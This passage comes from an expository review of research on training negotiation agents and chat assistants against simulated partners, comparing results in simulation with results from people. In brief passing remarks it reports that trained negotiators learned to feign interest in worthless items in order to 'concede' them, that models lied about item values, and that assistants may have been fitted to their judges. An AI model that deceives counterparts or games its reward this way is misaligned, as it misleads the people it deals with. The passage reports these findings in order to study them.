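| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points with the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 with people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner, an imitation model, usually gave in, but people often walked away, even though this left them with nothing. Lewis and colleagues report that the trained agents outperformed imitation with people, but for reinforcement learning alone this is true only if failed negotiations are excluded.

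People may also have had little reason to stay in the negotiation. When the researchers collected the original dialogues, they paid a bonus only for the maximum score. If they paid the same way in this test, a worker lost no money by refusing a six-point deal.

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) had people play a cooperative game with a model. In each game, a person asked the model nine questions about a hidden picture, then guessed pictures until they found it. One version of the model had learned to imitate human answers. The other had also practiced with a model that asked the questions, and earlier research had found that this practice made pairs of models better at the game. Over 560 games, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, a difference that wasn't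 statistically significant (*p* = 0.44).

The researchers concluded that improvement in games between models doesn't predict improvement in games with people. However, their other results suggest that the answering model hadn't improved much. When a model asked the questions, switching to the better-trained answerer reduced the number of guesses only from 5.6 to 5.3, or not at all, depending on the questioner. Most of the improvement came from the trained questioner, which was replaced by a person in the human games.

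*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves but learned rigid habits. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. The researchers also trained an agent with a simple model of human play based on recorded games between people. In a test with 60 people, this agent beat the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly tied with the best of them in the other two.

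The advantage over self-play agents was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and adapted to them, which the simulated human couldn't do. A simulation with a fixed partner can therefore underestimate how well an agent does with people.

### Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein returned to Deal or No Deal with a much more capable model. They varied how far the players' interests conflicted. If a player's own items are worth *X* points and the partner's items are worth *Y* points to the partner, the player's reward is

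*R* = *X* + *λY*.

With *λ* = 0, players care only about their own points, as in the original game. The game is then mixed, because the players want different items but both get nothing without a deal. With *λ* = 1, the game is fully cooperative, and with *λ* = −1 it is strictly competitive. If the player gets 6 points and the partner gets 5, the player's reward is 6 with *λ* = 0, 11 with *λ* = 1 and 1 with *λ* = −1.

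The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the rules but no example dialogues. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. The researchers kept the records with above-average rewards, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and started the next round with the new model. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, separately for each value of *λ*.

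At first, the copies of the model reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games, or about 34 out of 500. Their average reward in the mixed game was 0.4, so any game that earned even one point was above average, and the first round of filtering mainly taught the model to reach any deal.

To test the models with people, the researchers invited 60 crowd workers and collected 1,175 dialogues. Workers earned 20 cents per point in the mixed game and 10 cents in the cooperative one, so they had a reason to bargain and to accept a reasonable deal. The table includes the share of games that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, meaning that no other split would have given one player more without giving the other less:

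| Game and measure | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Mixed: valid agreements | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Mixed: Pareto-optimal deals | 2.2% | 46.0% | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| Cooperative: score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Cooperative: valid agreements | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |
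| Cooperative: Pareto-optimal deals | 5.8% | 89.6% | 16.3% | 38.0% |

This is strong evidence that training with copies of itself can help a model deal with people, because the same model played people before and after training, a program counted the points, and the improvements were large. But the model still reached fewer agreements with people than with its copies, and in the cooperative game far fewer of its games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal.

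The cooperative score of 11.6 with people also overstates the final model's performance. Scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round, while the agreement rates describe the model after ten rounds. The best possible average in the cooperative game is 15, so a model that reached agreement in 64% of games should average at most about 0.64 × 15 = 9.6. A developer looking only at self-play scores might have kept training past the point where the model worked best with people.

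The lower agreement rate with people explains about 27 points of the 52-point gap in Pareto-optimal deals, and worse deals explain the other 25. With copies, 98% of the cooperative agreements were Pareto-optimal (89.6 out of 91.0). At that rate, 63% of all games with people would have ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, instead of 38%.

The problem arose partly because people communicate differently from copies of the model. In the cooperative game, the trained copies wrote increasingly long dialogues and often told each other the exact value of every item. A copy can use all this information, but some human players didn't read the long messages in full and then submitted forms that didn't fit the model's.

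### Better at following the rules

Most of the improvement came from completing valid deals rather than from better bargaining. In the mixed game, dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives the average points per deal. With people, this was about 6.0 before training (0.8 / 0.133) and 6.4 afterward (4.9 / 0.765). If it had stayed at 6.0, the higher agreement rate would still have raised the average score from 0.8 to 4.6, a rise equal to more than nine-tenths of the actual gain.

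Liao and colleagues found the same thing by correlating scores with the number of training rounds. In mixed games with people, the correlation was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 when they left out the games without a score. In self-play, leaving out those games lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34. The copies learned to make somewhat better deals with each other, but this skill didn't carry over to people.

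Before training, the model made an error, such as submitting an invalid form, in 56% of cooperative games, and the program ended 22% of these games after five errors in a row. After training, errors occurred in less than 1% of games. The model also invented items and contradicted what it had just agreed less often. GPT-4 found such inconsistencies, including lies about an item's value, in 27% of the messages and proposals in the mixed game before training and in 6% afterward. By contrast, the negotiators that Lewis and colleagues trained had learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could "concede" them later.

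A small amount of human data worked about as well as self-play. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 300 successful human dialogues from the original study scored 4.8 with people in the mixed game, compared with 4.9 from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it slightly. Self-play is thus most attractive when nobody has collected human dialogues for the task.

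GPT-3.5's problem here was largely that it couldn't complete a deal at all. Its results therefore differ from those of agents that make more deals because they have learned agreeableness from scripts, though the two are easy to confuse. A newer model that already follows the rules would have much less to gain. Without training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 with a copy of itself in the mixed game and 8.8 in the cooperative one, far more than GPT-3.5 did at the start.

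### Failure in the strictly competitive game

Self-play transferred to people in the two games where it has no theoretical guarantee, but failed in the strictly competitive, zero-sum game. In that game, copies of the trained model learned to reach agreements with each other, but in preliminary tests the model failed to reach one with people in roughly 95% of games. The researchers therefore didn't run a full human study of this game. Instead, they had the model from each training round play 100 games against GPT-4, and found no improvement across rounds.

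The cause was the convention from the simplified game above. The model had learned to list the items its partner should receive, although it was instructed to list its own. Two copies that did this submitted compatible forms, but a person who followed the instructions submitted a form that conflicted with the model's. Few strictly competitive games ended in a deal with a positive score, so the researchers had also kept agreements worth zero points. Because the model had so few successes to learn from, a strange habit that happened to work could spread.

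The failure doesn't contradict the minimax theorem. Failing to agree scores zero in this game, and a player can always avoid a negative score by claiming every item. Either the two forms conflict and both players score zero, or the partner has claimed nothing and the player wins. Both players can do this, so the value of the game is zero, and an agent that never makes a deal achieves it. The theorem guarantees that a player can avoid losing, but not that it will be a useful negotiator. It also doesn't cover an agent trained for a few rounds by imitating its own best games, because that agent may not reach an equilibrium.

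The success in the other two games is harder to explain. GPT-3.5 could already use English, and the rules covered how to fill in the form. In the simplified game, this is like starting with *p* close to 0, so training strengthens the convention that people already use. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overspecialize, and that a model trained on text by many different people may act somewhat like a varied group of partners. They didn't test these explanations, and all their trained models were versions of GPT-3.5 playing one game. Many of the workers also played dozens of games, so some may have learned to work around the model's patterns, as the *Overcooked* players seem to have done.

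### Newer negotiators still need human tests

More recent training methods do appear to teach bargaining skills. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters on six negotiation and scheduling tasks. For sales of secondhand goods, the buyer's reward is the share of the bargaining range that it wins:

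(listed price − sale price) / (listed price − buyer's target).

A buyer who wanted the $100 chair for $80 and got it for $85 would score 15/20 = 0.75. The trained model averaged 0.583 on this task, up from 0.318, though GPT-5.5 scored 0.746. Before training, 3% of the model's opening bids as a buyer were below its target price, and afterward 78% were. This means the model changed its strategy as well as following the rules better. A human buyer in the original Sotopia study also opened below the target.

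But these scores come from simulated negotiations, and the negotiators that Lewis and colleagues trained also did well in simulation by bargaining hard. The same uncertainty applies to the buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). When a model played a seller who insulted the buyer, the trained buyer earned 0.501, while the best reasoning model in the comparison earned 0.139. A model told to be insulting may keep negotiating after a person would have left.

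In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), training by imitation made negotiators selective about which deals they accepted, but reinforcement learning then made them too eager to close deals. The paper acknowledges that its comparison of leading models includes no human counterparts, who may bargain differently.

Other researchers have tested negotiation agents with people, but they prompted the agents rather than training them in simulation. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with such agents. In *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course played the seller against an AI buyer, and 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. These studies show that human tests are practical on a fairly large scale, but can't establish whether training in simulation helps.

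People also bargain differently from language models. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people and language models in the same trading game. The models accepted most offers, while people made strategic concessions based on what they considered fair. The total gains from trade could look similar even when the behavior was very different. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a strategy game in which players make non-binding deals while competing to win. People preferred simpler deals than the models did and were significantly less likely to keep their agreements. An agent that has practiced only with reliable copies of itself may trust people too much.

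A direct test would have people negotiate with the same model before and after simulated training, without knowing which version they were negotiating with. The researchers would need to report the deal rate separately from the price, because an agent can get better terms in the deals it makes while causing more people to leave without a deal.

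## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with people

Suh and colleagues ran a test of this kind on writing assistants. People compared an assistant from before simulated training with versions from after it, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied only the simulated user in training, so the study can show how much the choice of simulator matters.

### One assistant and four simulated users

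The assistant started out as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 3 billion parameters. Its training tasks came from WildChat, a large collection of real people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A language model summarized what each person wanted, and the assistant had to discover the summarized intent in at most five exchanges.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the judges' score for each conversation with those for similar conversations. The assistant holds five conversations about the same intent, and each one gets an

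advantage = (its score − the average of the five) / the standard deviation of the five.

If the scores are 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the best conversation has an advantage of about 1.6 and the worst about −1.4. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the replies it gave in the best conversation and less likely to give those from the worst. A full training run used around 100,000 simulated conversations.

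The same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model plays all four simulated users. The basic role-player has instructions to act like a human user, be vague at first and make occasional mistakes. A second role-player uses a real WildChat user's opening message and makes up the rest. A third does the same with a random personality for each conversation, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.

The learned simulator also starts with a real opening message. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned it on what people wrote in about 269,000 WildChat conversations, including where they stopped, so it doesn't rely on a description of how users behave.

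### What people preferred

The researchers first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that break off before the assistant's last reply. Each assistant writes that reply, and language models that took no part in the training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The table also includes an assistant that trained without any simulated user, which a later part of this section describes. The win rates are against the untrained assistant:

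| Training partner | Requirements met (WildBench) | Win rate (WildBench) | Win rate (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | | |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% | not tested |

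The learned simulator leads the basic role-player by 7.9 points in requirements met. Real opening messages alone account for 3.0 of these points, and personalities add 1.1. A developer who has first messages from some real users but too little data to train a simulator could therefore get a good part of the benefit.

Suh and colleagues tested the assistants with 283 people. Each participant worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants, which answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better answer and explained why, and the conversation continued from that answer for at least five turns. A tie counted as half a win.

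Training with the basic role-player made no detectable difference. The assistant trained this way won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the learned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

The better assistant had a real but modest advantage of 58 to 42. Participants often described its answers as personal, natural and responsive to what they had already said, though some found them too long or too literary. They praised the role-player's assistant for complete drafts and clean structure, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

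The human study covered only writing, and the learned simulator's advantage would probably be smaller across everything people use assistants for. On WildBench, assistants trained with the learned simulator had their largest lead over those trained with the basic role-player in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in math or coding.

The study with people also compared the learned simulator with only the weakest role-player. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the learned simulator won 63.9% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the basic role-player, but only 58.5% against the one trained with a role-player that had personalities. If people's preference shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 57.3% to about 54%, which a study of this size could barely distinguish from a tie.

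The researchers trained each assistant only once, so the confidence intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. But the assistants ranked in the same order on WildBench when they repeated the training with a model half the size.

### How testing with the training partner hid the problem

Many researchers test a trained assistant with the same simulated user that trained it. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with every simulator, including one that had played no part in training. They had fine-tuned this extra simulator on newer WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

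| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personalities | Trained with learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Extra learned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 88.5 when the role-player acts as the user, and the one trained with the learned simulator scores 88.7. Their scores are 72.9 and 82.5 when the learned simulator acts as the user. A developer who tested only with the role-player would have seen a 20-point improvement over the untrained assistant and no reason to prefer another simulator.

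The assistant trained with the learned simulator scored highest with all the simulated users, including the role-players absent from its training, so its advantage isn't just familiarity with the simulator it trained with. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing an assistant with several simulators can be a practical substitute for testing it with people.

Substituting the learned simulator worked for ranking the assistants here, but it overstated the quality of one. The assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one by 12 points even when the learned simulator played the user, but participants saw no improvement. The scores in the simulated conversations came from the same judges that had supplied the training rewards, so training may have fitted the assistant to the judges as well as to the role-player. Testing with a new simulated user can't reveal that problem unless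 the judges also change.

### Why the gap grows during a conversation

The role-player's replies determine which situations the assistant practices in, so a predictable role-player covers only a narrow range, and the gaps matter more as a conversation goes on. Suppose each follow-up message from a real user has a 20% chance of being one that the role-player would almost never write, such as "no, the other one." Then 80% of conversations have had no unfamiliar messages after one follow-up, but only about 41% (0.8⁴) have had none after four. An unfamiliar message can also lead to a poor reply, which is likely to draw an even less familiar response.

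Suh and colleagues compared an assistant trained with the learned simulator to one trained with a role-player that used real openings. When the role-player acted as the user, the gap between the two assistants stayed about the same regardless of conversation length. When the learned simulator acted as the user, both assistants did worse in longer conversations, and the one trained with the role-player declined more steeply. In the human study, the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, though the figures for individual turns are imprecise.

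The decline in the simulated result may have another explanation, because the researchers compared average scores for conversations of different lengths. Users may keep talking when they haven't got what they want, so the longer conversations may have involved harder requests from the start. Scoring the same conversations after every turn would show how much of the decline comes from accumulating errors.

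### Larger simulators and recorded conversations

If role-players are weak training partners because they are unrealistic, a better language model might fix this. Suh and colleagues tried newer and larger models in the role with personalities and trained the learned simulator in three sizes. The 3-billion-parameter assistant stayed the same:

| Simulated user | Model | Requirements met (WildBench) |
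|---|---|---|
| Role-player with personalities | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 57.7% |
| | Qwen3, 14 billion | 57.5% |
| | Qwen3, 32 billion | 59.2% |
| Learned simulator | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.7% |
| | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.5% |
| | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 64.8% |

Training with stronger chat models that role-played users did not significantly improve the assistant in direct comparisons. Training with the largest learned simulator did, and the resulting assistant won 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently but not more like a person, while a larger learned simulator captures more of how people write.

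The second half of this explanation fits the data only loosely. Enlarging the simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting real users' messages, from 4.85 to 4.22, but the assistant hardly improved. Most of the assistant's gain came from the step from 14 to 32 billion, which lowered perplexity only to 4.01. The human study included only one of these six assistants, the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter learned simulator. The role-players were also far from the strongest models available.

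An assistant can also be trained without a simulated user. In the version that used recorded conversations, the assistant reads a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which the same judges score. The history is always real, but the training doesn't include the user's reaction to the new reply, so it doesn't reward asking a question whose benefit comes two turns later.

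On WildBench, this version tied with the learned simulator's assistant, winning 49.3% of their comparisons. WildBench favored this version because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In simulated conversations, the learned simulator's assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher with all five simulated users. No participants compared the two assistants, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice any benefit from simulating a good user instead of using the recordings.

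Combining recorded conversations with simulation may work better than using either alone. The learned simulator imitates people who were talking to older models, so its reactions may become unrealistic as the assistant improves and writes replies unlike any in the simulator's data. Suh and colleagues propose starting from the middle of recorded conversations and simulating only the next few turns, which would leave less time for errors to build up. The simulated part would still have to be long enough for the benefit of a clarifying question to appear.

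### A better result with a role-player

An earlier study had better results with a role-playing simulator. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant with a prompted chat model playing the user, then tested it with 201 people. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison assistant, and users spent 10.4% less time. Suh and colleagues took their basic role-player's prompt, scoring criteria and much of their human study from this work, so it is surprising that they found no measurable benefit from the same kind of training.

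The rewards in the two studies differ. CollabLLM estimates the value of a reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation and averaging their scores. Each score combines the quality of the result with a rating of the interaction and a penalty for length. In the writing tasks, the simulated user had an existing article as its target, and a program compared the assistant's final document with it. Suh and colleagues' simulated users had only a short summary of what somebody wanted, and their judges rated helpfulness without penalizing length. A role-player may be good enough when the reward is tied to a specific document and discourages long answers.

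CollabLLM's assistant was also larger than Suh and colleagues', with 8 billion parameters rather than 3 billion. A larger model may learn more from the same imperfect simulated user.

The human tests also measured different things. Wu and colleagues' participants each worked with one assistant and then rated the experience. Participants who see two assistants side by side can compare individual responses more precisely, but both assistants share a single conversation. If one asks a useful question and the participant picks it, the other also receives the participant's reply. This makes it harder for an assistant to benefit from planning ahead, which is the skill CollabLLM is meant to teach. Suh and colleagues didn't report whether any of their assistants saved people time.

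The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Suh and colleagues' confidence interval extends to a win rate of nearly 55%, so their role-player may have helped slightly. Retraining CollabLLM's assistant with a learned simulator and the same reward would show whether the simulated user or the reward caused the difference in results.

### Simulators that pass for people

A person could reply to the same message in many ways, but a simulator trained to reproduce the user's actual reply gets no credit for an equally plausible alternative. A newer approach, described in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewards a simulator for writing replies that a judge can't tell from the real user's.

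The judge, a large language model, reads some of the user's earlier messages and then two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply looks more like the user's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

A generated reply that the judge can't distinguish from the real one scores 4 and earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or higher earns 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator could learn to write replies that look more human than people's own, as the researchers saw in early experiments.

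Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick out the real user's reply. In chats with an assistant, they chose the new simulator's reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only imitated human replies. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, although the researchers treat a higher rate as better. Measured against 50%, the new method helped on Reddit, but in chats the simpler simulator was already close to ideal and the new one was chosen too often.

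This test covers the simulator's individual replies, not an assistant trained with it. A simulator could write convincing individual messages and still be too patient, or keep talking after a person would have left.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *ODYSSIM*, collecting 21.4 million interactions from 62 public sources, including chats with assistants, online forums and psychology experiments. They used this material to train a language model that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant, then applied reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks. The resulting model, OSim-8B, wasn't trained on τ-bench, but its reactions there scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, close to the 93.5 between different groups of people. That score relies on the word counts that make error reactions the weakest part of the User-Sim Index. It too is evidence only of how closely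 the simulator resembles people, and doesn't show how people get on with an agent trained with it.

### *MIMESIS* and a borrowed success rate

*MIMESIS* goes further by training an agent with its simulator. To build the simulator, the researchers first trained a model on ODYSSIM's material. They then taught it to produce a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they sent a message or what they thought of the reply. Finally, they trained it on 13 difficult user behaviors, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard or adding requirements late. In 41% of conversations early in this last stage, the larger of two versions announced the behavior instead of showing it, with phrases like "as a frustrated customer." A penalty soon stopped this.

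The researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on five kinds of task and tested it on eight, with nine simulated users that weren't used in training. Its average score across those users was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, and 29.5 after training with the *MIMESIS* simulator instead.

Using the simulator's private thoughts for coaching raised the score further, to 31.1. After each reply, another model reads the simulator's thought and next message and writes a short note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates the agent's original reply word by word. Each word gets the weight

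*w* = 1 / (1 + (*p* / *q*)⁵),

where *q* is its probability with the note and *p* its probability without. A word that the note makes twice as likely has a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely has a weight of 0.03. Training then favors the words with high weights. The agent gets no notes once it is in use, so the coaching helps only if the simulator's thoughts resemble what real users think.

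The improvement was much less consistent in customer service, the kind of task for which human results exist, and most of the benefit came from other tasks. The published τ-bench scores average 14.1 across the nine simulated users after training with GPT-5.5, 15.6 after training with the new simulator and 14.3 with coaching added.

*MIMESIS* reports no test of these agents with people. Results with unfamiliar simulators are encouraging because such simulators ranked assistants correctly in Suh and colleagues' study. But one assistant in that study improved by 12 points with an unfamiliar simulator and not at all with people.

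*MIMESIS* cites a human result to show that its simulator is realistic. It states that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real users, compared with 82.4% to 84.4% when leading chat models played the customer. The 63.6% figure almost certainly comes from an older study by Zhou and colleagues, who measured exactly that rate for a different model, GPT-5.2. *MIMESIS* describes no new conversations with people, and its other human reference values also match those in the older study.

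If GPT-5.5 was the agent in the simulated conversations, the comparison changes both the agent and the customers. Part of the extra success with chat models may then come from a better agent, not from easier customers. Using a different agent could also make a simulator look more accurate than it is. If GPT-5.5 would succeed with 72% of real people, a simulator in which it succeeds 64% of the time would seem almost perfect, although its customers would be too difficult. The same problem affects the larger *MIMESIS* model's calibration error of 6.9 points, the lowest of any simulator in the paper. If the paper names the wrong agent and GPT-5.2 was used throughout, the comparison is sound.

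One published example shows how a simulated customer can be too difficult. The instructions describe a customer who is reluctant to share information and wants to switch to the cheapest desk lamp. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave both. GPT-5.5, playing the same customer, gave its details immediately. The larger *MIMESIS* model kept refusing to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer. A simulator that makes some customers too difficult and others too helpful could produce a realistic average success rate and still teach an agent the wrong behavior.

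### Resembling users and being useful for training

Suh and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the τ-bench study. There, the four simulators trained to imitate users or sound human ranked below most chat models on the User-Sim Index, which combines measures of customers' behavior with success rates and survey ratings. UserLM-8B, which learned from WildChat users, scored 62.0, while the best chat model scored 76.0. Yet Suh and colleagues built their learned simulator in much the same way, and it produced the better assistant.

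The tasks explain much of this. The specialized simulators apparently had trouble following τ-bench's detailed instructions. Suh and colleagues' simulator only had to follow a one-sentence goal, and they expect it would also struggle on τ-bench. A model can write like a WildChat user and still poorly simulate a customer whose instructions involve two orders and a gift card.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. UserLM-8B is smaller than the 14-billion-parameter simulator that learned from people. But Suh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter version of that simulator also produced a better assistant for open-ended requests than any of their role-playing models did, including larger ones.

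Newer simulators also show that a model trained on human text can score well on the index. *MIMESIS* reports a version of the index without the survey ratings, on which OSim-8B scores 80.4, the larger *MIMESIS* model 80.2 and GPT-5.5 76.7. The same calculation gives UserLM-8B about 61. Both newer simulators were trained further after learning to imitate people, which probably helped them follow instructions, though uncertainty about the agent also affects part of these scores.

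The index and Suh and colleagues' experiment measure different things. The index measures whether simulated customers behave like people on average, but a simulator used for training needs to put the assistant in situations from which it can learn something useful. Simulators that do better at one may also do better at the other. The *MIMESIS* simulator scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the index and also trained the better agent, but with only two simulators this could easily be a coincidence. The researchers have a version of their simulator that was trained without the practice with difficult behaviors and scores only 73.9. Training an agent with each version and testing both agents with people would be a much better check.

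To find more specific signs of a useful simulator, Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations, had each simulator write the user's next message and compared it with the actual one on nine measures. Simulators that more closely matched people in meaning, spread of message lengths and when they stopped tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's average word length or use of capital letters made no visible difference. The learned simulator and the role-players differed most in stopping. The learned simulator usually stopped when the real user had finished, while the role-players almost never did, so an assistant trained with them had little chance to learn when a user already had what they wanted.
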